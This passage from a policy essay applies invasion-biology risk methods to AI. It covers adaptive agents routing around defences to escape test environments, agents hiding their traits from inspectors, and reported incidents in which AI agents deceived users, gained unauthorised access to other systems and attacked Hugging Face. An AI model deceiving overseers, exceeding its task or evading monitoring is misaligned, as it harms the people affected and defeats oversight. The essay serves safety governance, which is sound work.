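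The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can list the routes to harm beforehand. Müller and colleagues say that people knew every conceivable route to new animal-borne diseases before COVID-19, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts this, and expects it to be very hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. Both sides still support banning the release of self-replicating agents. Such a ban would also work against unlisted routes, so they can agree on it without resolving this disagreement.

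### Opponents who study the defences

An AI agent may test a defence, find that it holds and try something else. When OpenAI's agents lost their message board, for example, they soon set up another. Invading species do not search for gaps in this way; a zebra mussel larva does not look for a ship whose captain skips the seawater flush. Pathway-based screening relies on this, although people sometimes evade the rules to bring a species in.

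Security analysts had a similar argument about terrorists. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment based on event trees, diagrams that assign a probability to each branch of a possible attack. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment and published its report in 2008. The chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* found that event trees alone were not enough, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who choose what will achieve their objectives.

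*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises a formula that the department used to set priorities, partly because the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a guard is asleep on half of all nights and a burglar comes on exactly those nights. The chance of an attempt is 50 percent and the chance that the door is unguarded is 50 percent, so multiplying them gives a 25 percent chance of a burglary. The true figure is 50 percent, because the burglar chooses the nights when the guard is asleep.

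Other analysts defended the department's approach. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote their argument that all probabilities depend on current knowledge, so probabilities for terrorists are not fundamentally different from those for earthquakes. That reasoning is sound for placing a bet but causes problems when choosing a defence, because a defence changes what an attacker does, whereas strengthening buildings does not change where an earthquake strikes.

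The same applies to an agent trying to get out of a test environment. Suppose assessors know of three routes and have used data from earlier agents to estimate how often an agent tries each route and how often the attempt succeeds.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance that it works | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **45%** |

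The developer can either block route A completely or halve the chance of success on every route. If the share of attempts on each route stays fixed, agents will keep trying route A after it is blocked, and those attempts will fail. But an agent that has studied the defences will take the best remaining route.

| Defence | Risk if the shares stay fixed | Risk if the agent takes the best route |
|---|---|---|
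| None | 45% | 50% |
| Block route A | 15% | 40% |
| Halve every route's chance | 22.5% | 25% |

Under the fixed-probability model, blocking the most likely route cuts the risk by two thirds. Against an agent that switches routes, it cuts the risk by only a fifth. Defenders using the model would also choose the wrong defence, because halving every route's chance leaves a lower risk once the agent can choose. Brown and Cox reach a similar result for an attacker who has two possible plans and can find out beforehand whether the better one will work. Defending only against the better plan saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget between the two saves 576,000.

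The error is larger if assessors have missed a route. Suppose they have not thought of route D, which would work 35 percent of the time. If the developer blocked A, B and C, the fixed-probability model would give a risk of zero, but the agent would use D and succeed 35 percent of the time. A defence at a step shared by all four routes could halve D's chance of success along with the others', so pathway-based screening remains more useful at shared steps.

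Assessors can still use probabilities if they estimate them separately for each defence. Cox recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to every available defence and picks the defence that leaves the least damage. Assuming a best response is cautious for AI agents, since many have no harmful aim or know little about the defences. For a developer that blocks route A, the true risk is probably between 15 and 40 percent.

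An opponent may also use the assessment itself. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads a ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the two ranked most likely because the defender will be ready for them, avoids the two ranked least likely because they may not work, and carries out the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker read it. AI developers publish a good deal about the dangers they test for, and an agent that can search the internet could read it.

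But better information can sometimes reduce the danger. In one version of Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both plans gives up if neither will work. Telling OpenAI's agents that the scorer did not check their methods would probably have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, though it would also have made cheating on the tests easier.

Trait-based screening is also less reliable for AI agents, because an agent might conceal its traits during an inspection, which a weed cannot do. Boudry and Friederich accept that an agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives. They object that it would already need selfish motives to do so, so this cannot explain how selection produces selfishness. This is a sound point about evolution, but a tester has to worry about concealment wherever the motives came from.

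### Traits that change after the assessment

An AI agent's behaviour depends on its underlying model, instructions, tools and memory, and people can change any of these in minutes. Plants change too, as giant miscanthus did when breeders produced a fertile line, but an assessor can usually assume that a shrub will have much the same traits next year.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, showed how far behaviour can shift while the model stays the same. Over 25 rounds, they gave groups of 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. An agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and another charged them one unit per token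 they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.

Average accuracy began at 37 percent in both markets. It rose to 94 percent in the market that charged heavily for errors and fell to 10 percent in the one that charged heavily for tokens. Neither market rewarded wrong answers, but the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, and selection in the second market favoured prompts with instructions not to. One of them included the sentence "Silence is mandatory." The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and never learned the rules of the market.

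Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the rewording. In a third condition, the researchers replaced agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, although the rise was not statistically significant. The experiment also used only one model and measured arithmetic, which is very different from dangerous behaviour. Even so, someone who tested the agents in the first round would have been badly wrong about both markets. A test result for an AI system applies to the model together with its prompt and tools, and assessors should expect to repeat the test when any of these changes.

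Repeating tests is harder when an agent rewrites its own prompt or builds its own tools while it runs. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would have assessors check such systems for five properties:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
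- Rewards, market success or survival determine which versions continue.
- The system has access to browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources.

Under one proposal, developers would keep records of each system's ancestry and forbid it to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. These checks are closer to trait-based screening than most capability thresholds are, because they apply without anyone having to identify a route to harm. Nobody has yet tested whether systems with all five properties cause more harm than others.

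### Few past cases, and many copies

Australian officials can estimate a base rate from thousands of past introductions. AI developers have released far fewer distinct models, and cannot make up the difference by counting copies. If any two of *N* copies have a correlation of *ρ* in how they behave, they carry as much information about such systems in general as

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two. Pilgrim and colleagues allowed for this problem. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all 20 surviving agents descended from a single founder, so the researchers counted each run as one case. Their 5,000 answers per condition therefore gave them a sample of ten.

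Evolutionary theory does not yet supply the missing numbers either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) builds a mathematical model of how selection might act on AI behaviour, but acknowledges that several of its main parameters are hard to estimate. The model assumes that copies act independently, apart from shocks that affect them all, whereas real agents may coordinate. It also leaves out companies' choices about which systems to develop and deploy.

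The lack of cases most affects methods that depend on a base rate, such as choosing a cut-off score or deciding how seriously to take an alarm. It affects break-even analysis less, because that only involves working out what base rate would change the decision. For unknown attackers, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the action whose worst result is least bad across the range of plausible probabilities. If that rule is applied to an AI base rate, the decision depends on the most pessimistic figure in the range, so people have to argue about which figures are plausible.

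### Built on purpose and released for their benefits

A developer can retrain a model, take away its tools or stop running it. AI assessors can therefore ask for changes to a system, while weed assessors can only admit or refuse a plant. Boudry argues that companies already make such changes when they respond to apparent deception by training later versions against it. But they can train directly only against the deception they notice, and what remains may be harder to find.

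People also release AI systems because they want to use them, so the systems cannot be treated like stowaway species. A treatment that disabled every agent would destroy the product. Refusing a harmless AI system also loses much more value than refusing the typical pasture plant would have in northern Australia. A permitted list therefore looks much less attractive when the typical system it excludes is useful.

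This is where the two sides of the evolution debate differ most on policy. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and say that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits people lose, and thinks such caution did more harm than good with nuclear power and genetically modified rice. He makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and concedes that if the pessimists are right, even enormous benefits would not justify risking civilisation. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is.

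### What an analogy can supply

Analogies are a poor way to settle that question, because people can choose the one that suits their conclusion. Someone who compares an AI system to a charming baby chimpanzee that may attack its owner as an adult could as easily have chosen a golden retriever. The comparison shows that a trusted system might turn dangerous, but gives no reason to think it will. In the debate about evolving AI, optimists talk about dogs and chess computers, and pessimists about rabies and resistant bacteria. *Instrumental succession* makes the related objection that much speculation assumes AI will behave like a living organism, even though engineers, not evolution, built it.

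Analogies are hard to avoid in forecasting. Even a forecaster who extends current trends has to judge which ones will continue, and that judgement may rest on an unstated comparison. Stating an analogy clearly is useful because it makes the analogy easier to criticise, but it does not make the analogy evidence about how often something happens. For example, the share of introduced plants that do significant harm cannot be used to estimate the share of AI models that will.

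Invasion biology can offer useful methods, provided that somebody tests them on AI. Researchers could test a questionnaire by scoring models already in use as if they were new, as was done with known weeds, and checking whether the scores identify the models that later caused serious incidents. If they don't, developers should drop the questionnaire, however well the original worked in Florida. The critical size for groups of agents also came from ecology, and developers can check it by measuring real groups.

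## Early detection when prediction fails

Every screening method lets some harmful species through. In the earlier example, two of the 20 harmful species passed the test. Invasion managers therefore also use surveillance to find species that have already arrived, and try to remove them while they are still rare.

Invasive species managers act quickly because of what they call the invasion curve. As the infested area grows, costs rise and the chance of eradication falls. CAST's *Preventing the Next Plant Invasion* (2024) divides management along the curve into four phases: prevention, eradication, containment and long-term control.

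### Small infestations and large ones

Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn measured the second effect in *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (2002), using 53 weed infestations that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate since 1972.

| Area at the start | Infestations | Eradicated by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | 22 | 16 (73%) |
| 1 to 100 hectares | 14 | 5 (36%) |
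| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 13 | 3 (23%) |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 4 | 0 |

The other projects were still under way, so some may have succeeded later. But a short delay can matter a great deal. A weed that spreads outwards from one point at 50 metres a year covers 0.8 hectares after one year, 20 hectares after five years and 314 after twenty.

The pattern also holds for insects. Patrick Tobin and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, analysed 672 campaigns in 91 countries. A campaign's success depended on the size of the infested area and on how easily people could detect the species. It did not depend on the campaign's cost, probably because the most expensive campaigns had usually started late.

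California began treating *Caulerpa taxifolia*, an aquarium seaweed, within weeks of its discovery. Divers checking on eelgrass in a lagoon near San Diego noticed a patch of it in June 2000, and officials declared it eradicated in 2006, after a campaign that cost about $7 million. Biologists had seen about a square metre of the same seaweed off Monaco in 1984. Nobody removed it, and by 2000 it had affected about 131 square kilometres of Mediterranean seabed. It has since died back in many places there, so California may have avoided less damage than people feared.

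Florida's campaign against citrus canker, a bacterial disease, failed. Inspectors found the disease in Miami in 1995, when it already covered about 36 square kilometres. Crews destroyed millions of trees, but lawsuits by homeowners delayed the cutting, and hurricanes in 2004 and 2005 blew the bacteria across the state. The federal government gave up on eradication in January 2006, after the campaign had cost more than $600 million.

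### Prevention or a later cure

Brian Leung, David Lodge and colleagues (2002) worked out how to divide money between keeping a species out and dealing with it afterwards in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*. Their full model follows an invasion over many years, but the basic comparison is

expected cost = money spent beforehand + chance of establishment × cost if it establishes

Suppose a species has a 20 percent chance of establishing and will cost $30 million if it becomes widespread. Prevention costs $1 million and halves the chance of establishment. Surveillance also costs $1 million and has a 60 percent chance of finding the species early enough to eradicate it for $2 million. With surveillance, the average cost of an establishment falls to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30, or $13.2 million. The table gives the expected cost of each policy in millions of dollars, including cases where one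 of the two methods fails completely.

| Policy | Both methods work | Prevention fails | Surveillance fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Prevention only | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Surveillance only | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Both | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

If both methods work, adding prevention to surveillance saves only about $0.3 million, because the two guard against the same loss. Not knowing which will fail is a stronger reason to pay for both. If the three cases are equally likely, doing both costs $4.3 million on average, compared with $4.8 million for surveillance alone and $5 million for prevention alone.

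Leung and colleagues calculated that it would be worth spending up to $324,000 a year to keep zebra mussels out of a real lake with a power station. The US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 in 2001 on aquatic invaders in all the country's lakes.

### Finding species that nobody was looking for

Some surveillance targets a known threat. Port inspectors in Hawaii search for snakes because of what happened on Guam, and CAST credits the inspectors with keeping snakes from invading so far. Like any list of known threats, this kind of search can miss what isn't on the list, so inspectors looking for snakes may overlook a new ant.

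General surveillance is less focused. The divers who found the seaweed in California were there to look at eelgrass, but they knew the lagoon well enough to notice a plant that did not belong. Members of the public also find species this way. In 1998 a Chicago resident reported an odd beetle that was identified as the Asian longhorned beetle, and ten years later officials declared the city free of it. On Guam, people were complaining about a snake in their chicken coops while experts were still looking for a disease. Most public reports are of harmless native species, so an agency needs staff who can check them quickly.

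Biologists can also test water for *environmental DNA*, the traces that animals shed in skin, mucus and droppings. *"Sight-unseen" detection of rare aquatic species using environmental DNA* (Christopher Jerde and colleagues, 2011) describes the use of this method in the canals that connect the Mississippi basin to Lake Michigan. The researchers found DNA from Asian carp beyond an electric barrier built to keep the fish out, in places where conventional fishing surveys had caught none. The DNA alone did not prove that live fish were there, because boats, birds and dead fish can also carry it, but in June 2010 a commercial fisherman caught a live one beyond the barrier.

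Jerde and colleagues tested for two particular species, so their result concerns the method's sensitivity, not its ability to detect unexpected species. A broader version of the method reads the DNA of every fish in a sample and compares it with a reference library. It can reveal species nobody had thought to look for, though biologists can name only those in the library.

### When a quiet species seems harmless

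Kudzu arrived in the United States in 1876 as an ornamental vine. According to CAST, landowners later received about 85 million plants to improve their soil. It was clearly a weed by the early 1950s, but the Department of Agriculture did not list it as a common weed until 1970. It now covers about 3 million acres.

CAST reports that some species take decades or even centuries to start spreading. One possible cause is a change in what people plant. A Callery pear cannot fertilise itself, so a street lined with identical trees produces no viable seed, but different varieties can pollinate one another. Someone who watched a single variety for decades would have had no reason to worry.

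Sometimes a species seems to turn invasive suddenly even though its growth rate has not changed, because managers see only the later years. A population that begins with ten plants and doubles every five years takes 33 years to reach 1,000, when people may first notice it, and has 100,000 plants 33 years after that.

A few years without spread are weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 10 percent of established species will eventually spread, after delays that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 years. About 82 percent of those species will not have started to spread after ten years. By Bayes' theorem, ten years without spread lower the chance that a species will eventually spread only from 10 to 8.3 percent. A century without spread would lower it to 1.5 percent.

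### Records of AI incidents

AI developers have little experience of delayed detection, but they have already found incidents long after they happened. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

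METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the nearest thing to a shared register, with 44 entries by the summer of 2026. In each, an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores the cases for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it. In October, however, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

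The register cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 of the cases as the most interesting from its own tests, and companies supplied two anonymously. Of the 24 taken from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to notice or report. Maps of invasive species have the same bias, because the most sightings are recorded where the most naturalists live.

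Outsiders can find some incidents without a company's help. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) use open-source intelligence (publicly available information) to look for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing unwanted goals. This resembles relying on the public to report strange beetles. It can find behaviour that no tester thought to provoke, but it cannot detect what happens inside a company before release.

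METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings first.

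At present such access depends on the company's goodwill. According to METR (2026), OpenAI invited outside investigators for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, the last time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. The investigators welcomed this, but others objected that OpenAI had decided what the investigation would cover. Fortune (2026) quotes the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who said the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer set such limits after a crash. Fortune itself concludes that a regulator should be able to compel companies to hand over evidence.

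### What the law requires, and when

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The table draws on the California text published by the legal database Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
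| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Can the public report? | Yes | Yes |
| Annual anonymised summaries | From 2027 | From 2028 |

Both deadlines start running only when the developer becomes aware of the problem. New York's is 12 days shorter. That would have made little difference in a case like Anthropic's fourth, which went unnoticed for seven months, but it would matter more for an incident that staff spot immediately.

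Many incidents also fall outside the definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, so developers need not report incidents in those categories until harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may not know whether an incident meets those conditions until someone investigates it.

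At a hearing on 10 August, a California emergency services official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily and has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures. That would work much better for harm by unlisted routes, since a developer would not have to show that an event fits a known kind of harm. It would also produce more reports of trivial events. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports brief and allowing more time for less urgent ones.

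Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would expand California's incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but they are not yet law.

### Plans for losing control

A report is useful only if somebody can act on it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) reviews several recent response plans, including those from RAND, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and proposes his own. He defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Response plans can help only if control can still be regained. To prepare for cases where it can't, governments would have to invest beforehand in making society harder to overwhelm.

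Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from cases in which an AI system is working against the people responding. For accidents, he wants institutions to agree on responses in advance and have them take effect automatically, the way stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. An adversarial system would adapt, so officials would need authority to escalate step by step. Drastic measures could do great damage, and leaders may hesitate to order them unless society has prepared for the consequences. Florida's tree-cutting campaign faced a mild version of this problem.

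His framework leaves out detection, which may be the harder part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* addresses it with a method based on indications and warning, in which analysts watch for behaviours that could precede a loss of control, such as deception or acquiring resources without permission. This can warn of an unlisted route if the route begins with familiar behaviour. However, OpenAI staff saw such behaviour weeks before the July attack and did not recognise what it meant.

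### Can anyone eradicate software?

*Eradication revisited* (Myers et al., 2000) sets out the conditions for a successful eradication. The table applies five of them to AI models.

| Condition | A model that only its developer runs | A model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Money lasts until the job is done | Likely | Nobody clearly has to pay |
| One authority can take every necessary step | Largely, within the company | No, because copies are in many countries |
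| Removal outpaces reproduction | Yes, while the developer controls the computers | Doubtful, because copying costs almost nothing |
| People can find the last few | Usually, if the company keeps good records | No, because a stored copy gives no sign of itself |
| The target cannot return | Yes, unless someone steals or restarts it | No, because one remaining file is enough |

For an AI model, the equivalent of a weed's infested area is probably the number of separate people and organisations that hold a copy. A model that only its developer runs is like a weed in a single greenhouse. By the same measure, a popular downloadable model spreads so widely within hours of its release that eradication is no longer realistic, and its copies can persist like seeds that never die. Defenders can still repair the flaws that the model exploits, a form of long-term control that may make old copies less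 dangerous even if nobody deletes them.

Reporting laws are also weakest for less advanced models. California encourages developers to report incidents involving them but does not require it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that covers open models and the agents people build from them. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from computer to computer.

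### Harms that leave no time

Early detection can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

Governments had decades to respond to kudzu, so even a slow one could have acted. With software they may have only days. If a self-spreading program doubled its copies daily, one copy would become eight within New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and about 33,000 within California's 15-day deadline. According to The Decoder, the attack on Hugging Face involved some 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and was over before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

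Other harms are complete as soon as they occur. Nobody can recall a dangerous recipe once it is public, or be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen model. Surveillance can then help only against the next attempt, as when the zebra mussel's arrival led to rules that kept out later species. This depends on somebody reporting the first case, but New York's definition covers the theft of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury.
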